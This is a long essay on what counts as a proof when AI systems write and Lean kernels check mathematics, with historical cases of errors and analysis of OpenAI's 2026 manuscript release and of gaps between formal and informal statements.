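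In the proof that √2 is irrational, Prover asks Skeptic to suppose that √2 = m/n in lowest terms, and Skeptic agrees without believing it. Prover says that m² = 2n², so m is even. Skeptic can find no counterexample but may still ask why m must be even, and Prover answers that the square of an odd number is odd.

The request for clarity makes this more than a contest. A Prover who cared only about winning could get Skeptic to grant the axioms of number theory and then state Fermat's Last Theorem as the next line. Skeptic would have no counterexample, because the theorem is true, but the "proof" would fail because it would neither persuade anyone nor explain anything. Dutilh Novaes concludes that the two characters compete over each step but cooperate overall.

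Written proofs have only one voice because, Dutilh Novaes argues, the method has absorbed Skeptic, so authors answer objections before anyone raises them. A commenter on her post complained that this is false if it means that proofs literally are dialogues, and otherwise too weak to be interesting. She replied that the origins of a practice influence its nature. Her account works better as a description of what mathematicians do than as a claim that proofs literally are dialogues, and she has since applied it to peer review and to the reception of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

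In Proofs and Prompts, Friedman uses the dialogue to describe Lean. He treats its kernel as a mechanized skeptic, which accepts a claim only when the proof compels it to. He finds it an unsatisfying substitute for human skepticism, because doubting changes the person who doubts. He borrows an example from the mathematician David Bessis, in which somebody claims that a straight line can meet a circle in at most two points. A doubter tries to picture a line that meets it in three, fails, and is convinced by the failure. Friedman's teachers challenged his claims as training, even when they had no real doubt about them. A certificate gives the outcome of the challenge to someone who hasn't been through it, so Friedman says he takes it on authority.

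In Dutilh Novaes's terms, a kernel is stricter than a skeptic who can object only with counterexamples. It would reject the one-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because the steps are missing. But the steps only have to be ones its rules can process, and it would accept a million of them even if no reader could follow the whole proof. "Authority" is a slightly unfair word for this, since anyone with a computer can rerun the check, unlike an expert's opinion. However, rerunning it gives only the same yes or no, and Friedman's complaint is that a person gets little from that.

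The programmer who writes as sunshowers (2026), in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, regards the separation of validity from understanding as an achievement. Mathematicians have traditionally tied the validity of a statement to understanding it, and formal systems exist to separate the two. Someone who is confident in the system and in the software that implements it can then believe a theorem without understanding the proof. The two writers agree about what a certificate does but disagree about whether that is a good thing.

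### Proofs that people can share

Philosophers have proposed definitions of proof that would settle the matter in the critics' favour. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog, say that a genuine proof is both logical and intelligible. A logical proof is a deduction that a mechanical procedure can check. An intelligible proof consists of ideas that mathematicians can grasp, pass on to other experts and use to make further progress.

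For most of history, no one could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true, so the proof came with some understanding. AI systems can now produce the logical proof alone. De Toffoli and Duede call the result an answer but not a solution, and compare it to the computer in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which gives 42 as the answer to life, the universe and everything.

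They say they are not criticizing formal proof, and they note that an argument full of ideas can also fail to establish its conclusion. Their example is William Thurston's geometrization theorem for a class of three-dimensional spaces. The theorem was a major insight, but according to two other mathematicians, its incomplete proofs became an obstacle to people in the field.

After the announcement of the Riemann proof, De Toffoli and Duede argued in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that intelligible proofs are also valuable because they give readers a reason to believe a result that does not depend on anyone's testimony. They concede that mathematicians in practice trust one another about work outside their own expertise, but maintain that any of them could in principle check a proof alone.

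### Three claims that need different evidence

These arguments support three different conclusions, and the critics often slide from one to another: that formal proofs are unreliable, that they are not proofs at all, and that they are reliable proofs but do not give mathematicians enough. DeMillo and Lipton assert all three within a few pages, although near the end they say that they have no wish to outlaw Lean-verified proofs and that machine proofs offer one of several "different grounds for rational inference".

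Whether formal proofs are unreliable depends on how often checkers and formal statements go wrong and how often referees do. The regress cannot settle this, because every method of checking rests on something unchecked. A referee relies on memory, attention and the papers that the author cites. DeMillo and Lipton also overstate the number of things a reader has to trust. They include the AI model's chain of reasoning and the translation of that reasoning into Lean, but Lean's kernel checks the finished proof wherever it came from, so a reader has to trust the translation only for the statement and its definitions. They also predict that provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, but their own paper counts 162 of OpenAI's manuscripts as machine-verified, and the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in the same month.

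Their better argument is against relying on a single check. A theorem that many people have restated and reused has passed many different tests, while a certificate is only one. In 1979 De Millo and colleagues warned of a "Titanic effect", in which designers who believe that a system cannot fail remove the redundancies that would have limited the damage. Mathematicians who stopped reading proofs because a kernel had accepted them would be making that mistake. They could avoid it by keeping several kinds of check, including the kernel.

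### Results that few people have read

The claim that formal proofs are not proofs conflicts with how mathematicians already behave. The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry, took about a hundred authors and, by Asperti and colleagues' count, more than 10,000 pages in 500 journal articles. Very few people can have read all of it, yet mathematicians use it. After three years with Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, the referees reported that they believed it but could not check it thoroughly, and the journal published a short version.

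De Toffoli and Duede answer that somebody could check such a proof in principle. But a person could also check a formal proof in principle, line by line, and would need less background to do it, so independence from testimony does not distinguish the two kinds of proof. The difference is that a specialist who reads one of those 500 articles can expect to find an idea, while someone who reads a machine-written formal proof may find only a very long list of correct steps. The definition therefore has to rest on intelligibility alone.

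DeMillo and Lipton's version is harder to defend because it depends on a proof being read and absorbed. Their 1979 paper estimates that mathematicians ignore most published theorems, yet nobody concludes that those papers contain no proofs. Heegner's paper contained a proof before anybody took it seriously. Requiring only that a proof be readable is more plausible, but readability comes in degrees and can improve, since a person or another AI system may rewrite an opaque argument. A text could then become a proof years after a kernel accepted it. Nothing rules that out, but it makes the question look like one about how to use the word "proof". The word does matter for credit and prizes. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, explains its interest in one of the prize problems by saying that a proof brings understanding as well as certainty.

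Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, go further and argue that proofs generated by language models can never give properly mathematical justification, even after computer verification or human checking. The claim about human checking is difficult to accept. If a mathematician reads such a proof, follows every step and can explain it to a seminar, that would satisfy the requirements of Friedman and of De Toffoli and Duede, whatever produced the text.

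### Whether a formal proof stands behind every good one

The quarrel over the word rests on an older dispute about why an informal proof justifies its theorem. On what philosophers call the standard view, it does so because it could be turned into a formal proof. Hamami defends a version in which a proof is rigorous if and only if people can routinely translate it into a formal one. Avigad holds that to judge a proof correct is in effect to judge that a formal derivation exists, whether or not the reader thinks in those terms. The philosopher Jody Azzouni thinks this link to formal proof explains why mathematicians agree so readily about which proofs are correct. Two theorems of logic, which Burgess and De Toffoli recall in *What is Mathematical Rigor?*, strongly support the view. One shows that whatever has a formal derivation follows from the premises, and the other that whatever follows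 from the premises has a formal derivation.

On the standard view, an informal proof convinces because it abbreviates a formal derivation. If that view is right, a kernel checks the same derivation, and critics can hardly object that machine-checked proof is something different, so they attack the view itself. Michael Detlefsen points out that mathematicians seldom formalize their proofs and don't write them in a way that makes formalizing routine. Fenner Tanswell observes that one informal proof can have many formalizations, which makes it odd to call the proof shorthand for any one of them. Brendan Larvor, in *On the unreasonable reliability of mathematical inference*, puts a dilemma to Avigad. Either an informal proof is just an abbreviated derivation, or it is something else and translating it is a creative act.

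Experience supports Larvor on the last point, since the team that formalized Scholze's theorem had to find a new argument along the way. Nesterov describes something similar in computing. John von Neumann expected low-skilled workers to turn instructions into machine code because he thought the job was purely mechanical, but it became a highly skilled profession. Still, a translation that takes skill may preserve what made the original correct.

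Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) make the most thorough attack in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*. They argue that logicians built formal systems to capture arguments mathematicians already accepted, so the success of formalization is to the logicians' credit and does not explain why the arguments were good. When a formal standard has threatened useful mathematics, mathematicians have tended to keep the mathematics. In the early twentieth century, for example, L. E. J. Brouwer and his followers wanted any proof that something exists to show how to construct it. Most mathematicians rejected this restriction because they would have lost too much useful mathematics.

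Weatherall and Wolfson also argue that a proof need not be correct to be valuable. In the 1890s Henri Poincaré founded algebraic topology in a paper with many errors. He asserted that any three-dimensional space with the same homology as the three-dimensional sphere (roughly, the same pattern of holes) must be that sphere. He later found a counterexample, and his corrected question, the Poincaré conjecture, occupied topologists for about a century. The mistake was fruitful, but the benefits came after Poincaré discovered it. A community that could not tell correct arguments from incorrect ones would have gained much less from it.

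Weatherall and Wolfson concede that they do not expect anyone to find a widely accepted proof that no formal system could capture. Both sides can therefore agree that good informal proofs have formal counterparts and that a formal proof guarantees its statement, given the axioms. They disagree about whether the formal proof explains the informal one or the reverse, but neither answer would make a kernel's results less reliable.

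### What certainty leaves out

Few people dispute the remaining claim, that a correct formal proof is not enough. Avigad (2026), a long-standing supporter of formalization, writes in *Mathematical Understanding* that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow asks in *The Purpose of Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026) whether anyone would be satisfied by a verified but unintelligible proof that P ≠ NP, the field's central conjecture. Buzzard, who has done as much as anyone to promote Lean, said of the Riemann hypothesis after the machine-checked proof, "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

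A checker's verdict can still be useful even if it is not enough. The 1979 paper lists use in other proofs as one of the things that make a theorem part of mathematics, and people can use a theorem without having read its proof. Once they know a statement is true, they can also stop looking for counterexamples. Mathematicians may also find another proof later. DeMillo and Lipton mention that Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg won admiration for an elementary proof of the prime number theorem half a century after others had proved it.

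*After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes a lecture in which Tao asks mathematicians to care less about being first to solve a problem and more about "proof digestion", the work of explaining a result, refereeing it and finding its right proof. DeMillo and Lipton report his worry that undigested machine solutions discourage people from exploring other routes. Both the change he hopes for and the discouragement he fears could happen. Erdős and Selberg had reason to think that colleagues would value a second proof, but a young mathematician today might doubt it.

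DeMillo and Lipton propose that an AI company choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, which by policy accepts all reasonable abstracts, and send someone to explain the result and take questions from the floor. This would be a good way to find out whether anybody understands the proof, but a poor way to check whether the theorem is true, because a speaker could be unable to answer any question about a correct proof.

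## How fast errors are found, then and now

In the nineteenth century, a faulty theorem could stand for years before anyone objected in print, whereas OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. This looks like a large change, though how large depends on what mathematicians were doing in the years before an objection appeared, since finding an error and finding the idea that removes it are separate tasks.

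### Cauchy's theorem and Abel's exception

Cauchy's 1821 textbook contains a theorem that the sum of a convergent series of continuous functions is continuous. In 1826 Abel remarked in a footnote that the theorem seemed to have exceptions. His example was sin x − (sin 2x)/2 + (sin 3x)/3 − …. Between −π and π the sum equals x/2, so it approaches π/2 as x approaches π. But every term is zero at π, so the sum drops to 0 there. Fourier had printed the same series in 1822, a year after Cauchy's book appeared.

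Abel showed that the theorem had an exception, but not where the proof went wrong. Cauchy had split the sum into its first n terms and a remainder. The sum of the first n terms is continuous, so a small change in x changes it only slightly. The remainder is tiny once n is large. Cauchy concluded that a small change in x changes the whole sum only slightly.

But the n needed to make the remainder tiny may depend on x. Cauchy eventually published a calculation that shows this. Let y be the distance from the jump, so that the series becomes sin y + (sin 2y)/2 + (sin 3y)/3 + …. At the point y = 1/n, the sum of the terms after the nth approaches about 0.62 as n grows. The remainder shrinks to zero at any fixed y, but for every large n there is a point closer to the jump where it is still near 0.62.

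George Stokes in Cambridge and Philipp Seidel in Munich independently identified the problem in 1847–48. Stokes described the series as converging infinitely slowly near the jump. The modern remedy is to require uniform convergence, meaning that for every positive ε a single n keeps the remainder below ε at all values of x. Cauchy's argument then works. If n keeps the remainder below ε/3 everywhere, and x is close enough to a that the sum of the first n terms changes by less than ε/3, then the whole sum changes by less than ε. Weierstrass had used uniform convergence in an 1841 manuscript, which was not published until 1894.

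Abel's exception appeared five years after the theorem, and the explanation took another twenty-one years. Cauchy restated the theorem in 1833, seven years after Abel's footnote, and did not add the missing condition until 1853.

Historians disagree about whether the 1821 theorem was false. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, drawing on Abraham Robinson's modern theory of infinitesimals, argued that Cauchy's number line included points infinitely close to π, and that Cauchy required the series to converge at those points too. On this reading, Abel's series doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, because at a distance of 1/n from π, with n infinite, the remainder is still about 0.62. But the 1821 book doesn't spell out any such requirement, and Cauchy wrote in 1853 that the statement needed modifying to leave no exceptions. The ordinary reading, that the theorem was false, seems more natural. If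 Lakatos was right, however, what lasted from 1821 to the 1840s was an ambiguity rather than an undetected error.

### Kempe's proof and other long delays

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and Percy Heawood found the flaw in it eleven years later.

Every map has a region with at most five neighbours. Kempe set such a region aside, assumed the rest could be coloured with four colours, and tried to put the region back. This is easy unless its neighbours already use all four colours. In that case he took, say, a red neighbour and every region he could reach from it through only red and green regions, and swapped the two colours along that whole chain. The colouring remains valid, and the swap may free a colour for the missing region. With five neighbours Kempe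 sometimes needed two swaps, and he made both at once. Heawood drew a map of 25 regions on which either swap works alone but doing both gives neighbouring regions the same colour.

Heawood refuted Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem, which left the theorem open, but he showed that Kempe's method proves that five colours are enough. Peter Guthrie Tait published a separate proof of the four-colour theorem in 1880, and it lasted until Julius Petersen objected in 1891.

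In 1910 Max Dehn published a lemma stating that if a loop in three-dimensional space bounds a disc that crosses itself only away from its edge, the loop also bounds a disc that doesn't cross itself. Hellmuth Kneser found a gap in Dehn's proof in 1929, and a correct proof did not appear until 1957.

| Claim | Published | Fault reported | Sound version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cauchy, sums of continuous functions | 1821 | 1826 (Abel) | 1847–48 (Stokes, Seidel) |
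| Kempe, four-colour theorem | 1879 | 1890 (Heawood) | 1976 (Appel, Haken) |
| Dehn, loops and discs | 1910 | 1929 (Kneser) | 1957 (Papakyriakopoulos) |

These cases are famous partly because the errors lasted, so we can infer little from them about the typical delay. Colleagues surely corrected some errors by letter within a week, and other errors must remain in papers that nobody has read for decades.

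Reporting an error does not guarantee that anyone accepts the report. In 1991 Mikhail Kapranov and Vladimir Voevodsky published a theorem about algebraic models of spaces. In 1998 Carlos Simpson posted an argument that it was false. Voevodsky, a Fields Medalist, remained sure the theorem was right until the autumn of 2013, and later cited the episode as one of his reasons for turning to proof assistants. A proof assistant's kernel would have shortened those fifteen years, since the two sides could have disputed a particular line instead of weighing each other's judgement.

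### The October release in numbers

Some published counts for OpenAI's October 6 release differ. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups. By November 20, Quanta was counting 377 results. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that most results came from one prompt to one AI agent.

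OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company's announcement, gives no totals that would settle the matter. In it OpenAI writes that "many" of the proofs have Lean versions and promises to add more. The counts of machine-checked work do rise with time, though they also measure different things:

- 162 manuscripts verified in Lean on October 8, in Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), the same number that DeMillo and Lipton use.
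- 42 per cent with a complete Lean certificate on October 10, according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*. If they mean 42 per cent of the 372 problems, that is about 156.
- 290 theorems with some Lean code on November 12, by Buzzard's count on Xena. He puts the share of manuscripts with Lean code at about 45 per cent, and notes that for around 38 of the theorems the code doesn't state the paper's main result.

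Most likely, 162 was roughly right for complete proofs in the first days, and 290 includes later and partial ones. Neither number shows how much of the release a kernel has checked unless it is given with its date and the manuscripts it covers.

On October 7, less than 24 hours after releasing them, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. By October 10 OpenAI had also repaired 14 others, and Leech and colleagues regard this as normal for research at the frontier.

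That makes 17 of 722 manuscripts, or 2.4 per cent, within four days. This is a minimum, since nobody could have read the whole release by then. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that some results without a formal proof "could have issues". The part of the release that Lean had not checked is much like Kontorovich's imaginary system, in which one paper in a hundred is flawed and nobody can tell which.

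### What refereeing the release would cost

If two referees each spent 20 hours on each of the 722 manuscripts, the total would be 28,880 hours, or about 16 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year.

OpenAI reports an average of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. If each of the 722 manuscripts counts as a result, the total is 2,166 machine-hours. If each of the 372 problems does, the total is 1,116, and checking would take between 13 and 26 hours of a specialist's time for every machine-hour of writing. If the model spent three hours on each of the 4,000 or so problems it attempted, it used about 12,000 hours, and the upper ratio drops to roughly 2.4, though referees never have to read the failed attempts.

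The 20 hours are a guess, and too low for some manuscripts. The release includes a 199-page paper proving that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. A referee who spent 20 hours on it would have about six minutes per page.

Sixteen person-years of work could be finished in a week if 1,444 mathematicians each took one report. But each would have to be a specialist in the right subject and willing to put other work aside, and the manuscripts depend on one another. For example, a 62-page paper in the release addresses Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether any algorithm can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on two other new results from the same release. A referee has to read those as well or take them on trust, and the sign error shows how a mistake in one paper can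 affect others that rely on it.

Formal proof removes some of this labour. Buzzard's 290 theorems include 38 or so incomplete cases, which leaves about 250. If each of these spared the referees one manuscript, the total would fall to about 18,900 hours, or ten and a half person-years. Somebody would still have to compare each formal statement with the paper, and the remaining manuscripts would need as much reading as before.

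### Machines that look for mistakes

The calculation assumes that only people and kernels check proofs, but AI systems now check them too, in ordinary prose as well as in Lean. Math, Inc., whose agent Gauss formalized the sphere-packing proofs, also has systems that can find and correct minor errors in papers, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*.

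The best figures on mathematics written in prose come from *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) by Tim Gehrunger, a postdoctoral researcher at ETH Zurich. He and his colleagues at MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from arXiv preprints and search for explicit counterexamples. They then had each counterexample verified and sorted by severity. An "edge" case is a statement that is literally false but whose intended meaning is clear, a minor error has a simple repair, and a major error requires reworking a central claim.

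| Worst finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge case | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The older papers had been public for 2 to 21 months when the study appeared, and a model could find a major error in about 39 of them. This is a useful estimate of how many papers still contain major errors after ordinary reading, though referees may not yet have seen them.

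The fall since August is harder to interpret because the 1.46 per cent rate represents only two of 137 papers. A true rate anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 per cent would fit the data, so the improvement could be very large or quite modest. The share of papers with no counterexample also rose steeply and is based on larger counts, so the whole change is unlikely to be luck.

Gehrunger offers two explanations. The first is that authors may be running their drafts through an AI model and correcting them before posting, as many colleagues have told him they do. In that case the literature is improving. The second is that a model may find it harder to spot errors in an argument that a model wrote, and over a quarter of arXiv papers in those two months acknowledged using AI. In that case some of the errors are still there. Checking the same papers another way, such as by formalizing a sample of them,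 would help to distinguish the two explanations.

A more basic limit is that a search for counterexamples can expose a false theorem but not a bad proof of a true one. Such a search would have caught Cauchy's theorem as most people read it, since Abel's series is the kind of counterexample the model was searching for. It would have missed the error in Kempe's proof, because the four-colour theorem is true and so has no counterexample. The study's figures therefore leave out all errors like Kempe's.

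Readers can also use AI models to look for those errors. On November 20, 2026, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted a 940-page draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Masullo had written it without AI, and the mathematician Brian Conrad had already spent months on it. Roughly eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil wrote that readers had found problems in the proof "with the assistance of different AI models" (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). At six minutes a page, one referee would have needed 94 hours to read the draft once.

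This is much faster than Heawood's eleven years, but it is a single case, and it drew unusual attention because Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had released a machine-checked proof of the same hypothesis that day. A reported problem may also be a misreading, or one that Masullo can repair. Unlike a kernel, an AI reviewer gives an opinion, so a person has to check each complaint. But checking a complaint about one page is far easier than finding the page, so even a reviewer that is often wrong can save a referee a lot of time.

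### Errors and concepts

In the older cases, slow detection seems to have accounted for the smaller part of the delay. Abel published his exception after five years, and Stokes and Seidel explained it 21 years later. Heawood's objection came after 11 years, and a sound proof of the four-colour theorem took another 86. Kneser's came after 19 years, and the repair took another 28. If someone had reported each fault the day after publication, mathematicians would still have waited about two decades for one repair and longer for the other two.

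Mathematicians lacked the ideas they needed to repair some flawed proofs. Analysts in 1826 had no term for the difference between a series that converges at each point and one that converges uniformly, at all points together. Once they had one, they found that the distinction also matters for integrating a series term by term, and asking about it became standard for any limit. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken kept Kempe's general plan for proving the four-colour theorem, but they needed many more map fragments than he had considered and a computer to check them.

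It is much less clear whether AI has shortened this part of the work. OpenAI repaired 14 manuscripts in four days, so patching has certainly become faster. The model's approach to Hilbert's tenth problem is more than a patch, because it avoids having to describe the whole numbers inside the fractions with a formula of a particular kind, a step that had blocked people for years. Leech and colleagues doubt the originality of the zeta paper. It introduces a new sieve, a technique for counting numbers by excluding others, but presents its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Four other manuscripts in the release already cite it.

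Two months is too short a time to tell whether any technique in the October release will become standard. The concept of uniform convergence spread slowly after 1848, and it became part of every analyst's training largely because Weierstrass taught it in Berlin from the 1860s on.

Faster detection could also make new concepts less likely. An AI reviewer in 1826 would have raised Abel's series as an objection, and the author could have produced a correct paper by narrowing the theorem to a safe class of functions. Abel did much the same when he proved continuity for power series, which was all he needed. Stokes and Seidel went further because they wanted to know what happened near the jump. A counterexample found before publication goes to one author, who has a deadline and can simply narrow the theorem, whereas Abel's was in print for other people to study.

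The same tools could have the opposite effect if people kept the results. GPT-6.1 Sol found about 200 minor errors and 39 major ones in the older group of papers. A sign error among them would be of little wider interest, but several authors in unrelated fields may have made the same natural assumption and been wrong for the same reason. A mathematician who searched the list for such shared mistakes would have evidence closer to what Stokes and Seidel worked from.

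## Whether the checked statement says what people mean

A proof checker's kernel would have rejected Kempe's proof, which contained a mistake. Cauchy's trouble in 1821 came at least partly from a definition, and a kernel does not help with that. Lean's developers warn in its manual that Lean cannot check whether a proved statement is the one people intended.

### Fermat's Last Theorem with zero allowed

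Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. On Xena, Kevin Buzzard gives an attempt at writing it in Lean that amounts to this:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → ∀ a b c : ℕ, a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

In words, the statement is that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but its natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. To repair it, the author has to require a, b and c to be positive.

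This slip does little harm, because no proof of a false statement will compile, and an author who keeps failing will eventually look at the statement. A statement that claims too little is more dangerous. If the author remembers to exclude zero but types n ≥ 4, the statement is true and a correct proof of it will compile, but the statement leaves out cubes. If the author accidentally writes two conditions that no numbers can meet together, the proof takes a line or two, since any claim about the members of an empty collection is true.

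### Four questions for a Lean file

Buzzard proposes four questions to ask about Lean code before trusting it, especially if an AI wrote it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes all four.

1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one? This is the question that the Fermat example fails.
2. Does the code compile? The answer can be expensive to get. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could make no claims until he saw the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
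3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated? A file can compile with a hole in a proof or with an extra axiom that does the real work.
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? Running the proof through independent kernels makes this less likely.

Software can do most of the work of checking compilation, axioms and kernels. A person has to judge whether the two statements match, which Buzzard thinks a Lean expert can usually do easily. But for many papers in OpenAI's October release, nobody had answered all four questions by mid-November. Buzzard had no reason to think any of the papers would fail.

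Buzzard gives a figure of around 38 theorems out of 290, about 13 per cent, whose Lean code does not state the paper's main result. This is why the question of what the code states comes first. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an inequality in algebra open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily think that Lean had verified a proof of the whole conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that it had. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before finishing some of the formalizations.

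Papers can also differ from their code in less obvious ways. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, write that many of the release's pairs of informal and formal texts "diverge in subtle or significant ways". They don't say how many, so the 13 per cent covers only the most obvious cases.

### Statements that take thousands of lines

A formal statement is easy to compare with the informal one when it uses only familiar notions. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests language models on conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, relies on this. Its conjectures mostly involve whole numbers and elementary operations, so there is little room for error in translating them.

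Most research mathematics uses objects that rest on other definitions, so a reader checking a formal statement has to check those definitions too. The Hodge conjecture, one of the Millennium Prize problems, concerns which features of a geometric space come from smaller pieces described by polynomial equations. Buzzard reports that a proposed Lean version of just the statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because the library does not yet define some of the notions it needs. A textbook can state the conjecture much more briefly because its readers already know what the terms mean.

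The classification of finite simple groups is a case where the formal statement comes with a proof. In October 2026 the company Axiom released a Lean proof of the whole theorem, which its AI agents wrote in 24 days. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the code at about 43.1 million lines. The theorem states that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. Stating this in Lean requires a definition of every group on the list. Mathlib lacks definitions of most of the sporadic groups, and Axiom's statement takes these from Tau Ceti, a library that AI systems wrote. According to Buzzard, the relevant definitions are in around 5,600 lines of that library.

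The 5,600 lines of definitions are roughly one line in 7,700 of the project, so formal proof has saved a reader nearly all the work. *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods and the oversight of AI, endorses this division of labour, in which people check only that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. But the definitions cover some of the most complicated objects in algebra, and 5,600 lines is still a lot to read. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

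He argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it. This is a good argument for ruling out omissions. If Tau Ceti had the wrong definition of the Monster, the largest sporadic group, the real Monster would be a finite simple group missing from the list, and the statement would be false. The argument is weaker for definitions that are too broad, because a list with an extra entry is still complete. In the extreme case, somebody could define "sporadic" to mean "simple but not in any of the families", which would make the theorem trivial. Nobody suggests that Axiom did anything like this, but the kernel's acceptance alone would not reveal it.

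People can test a definition by proving things they already know about the object. The Mathieu group M₂₄, for example, has 244,823,040 elements, and a faulty definition would be unlikely to produce exactly that number. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) builds 15 of the 26 sporadic groups, including M₂₄, and proves their sizes and that they are simple. If someone proved in Lean that these groups are the same as the ones in Tau Ceti, that would test both sets of definitions without anyone reading either in full. There is no such test for a conjecture like Hodge's as a whole, though its component definitions can be tested individually.

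### Matching a proof to a trusted statement

Once people trust a formal statement, a program can check that a submitted proof proves that statement and not a similar one. Lean's manual recommends always doing this for proofs that may be "malicious", including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

It recommends *Comparator*, a tool that the nonprofit that develops Lean originally wrote for a series of AI competitions. Comparator takes two files. The person who wants the proof provides the challenge file, which states the theorem and usually leaves a hole for the proof. Whoever claims to have a proof provides the solution file, which contains the theorem and that proof. Comparator builds both files in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, and compares the two statements and every definition they use. It then checks that the proof uses only permitted axioms and runs the proof through the kernel.

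Comparing the definitions is essential because the same line can mean different things in different files. Suppose a solution file defined a prime as any odd number. It could then contain the exact statement that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, which is an open problem, along with a very short proof. Comparator would reject the file because its definition of a prime differs from the one in the challenge.

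The result is only as good as the challenge file. If the producer of a proof also writes the challenge, a match shows merely that the producer was consistent. OpenAI's file for the Lech paper, which states a corollary and not the conjecture, is in a folder of comparator challenges.

Some challenges leave a definition for the solver to fill in. In an example from the tool's documentation, the solver must supply a proposition and prove it equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The intended answer is "true" or "false", but the program would also accept the Riemann hypothesis itself, since it is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, on every solution to such a challenge. An ordinary challenge avoids the problem by fixing the statement in advance. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) matched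 the November proof against a challenge of this ordinary kind, and all five of the proof's main theorems agreed with it.

### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

Even if the formally checked statement matches the one in a paper, the paper's written proof may still be wrong. This became a practical question on September 8, 2026, when OpenAI announced that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can become infinite in finite time under an outside force. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the accompanying Lean proof among the year's main achievements in autoformalization. OpenAI described the Lean code as a formalization of the results in its paper.

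*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of OpenAI's paper with the Lean version and finds differences. One concerns a smooth function F with average zero on a torus (a square with opposite sides joined). Let N be the operation that takes a function's rate of change in a certain fixed direction, and let N⁻¹ be its inverse. OpenAI's paper bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest estimate in Lean uses the first m + 5.

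The extra derivative comes from a different calculation. F is a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, where a larger k means a faster wave. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the size of the wave at k shrinks at least as fast as 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴. Undoing N can enlarge it by a factor of about |k|, and taking m derivatives enlarges it by about |k|ᵐ, which leaves 1/|k|³. There are roughly |k| waves of each speed, so the total behaves like the sum of 1/|k|², which is finite. The Lean proof leaves 1/|k|⁴ instead, which also has a finite sum but requires one more derivative of F.

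The Lean estimate is therefore weaker. That may not matter in this proof, since F has derivatives of every order, but a mathematician who wants to use the sharper estimate elsewhere can rely only on the prose.

The other example comes from the proof that two solutions of the same problem must have the same velocity. Both versions bound an integral that involves the difference between the solutions. In the paper the bound depends on the size of the difference, and in Lean it also depends on how steeply the difference varies. The paper cites a theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses a different argument that needs only an easier fact about them.

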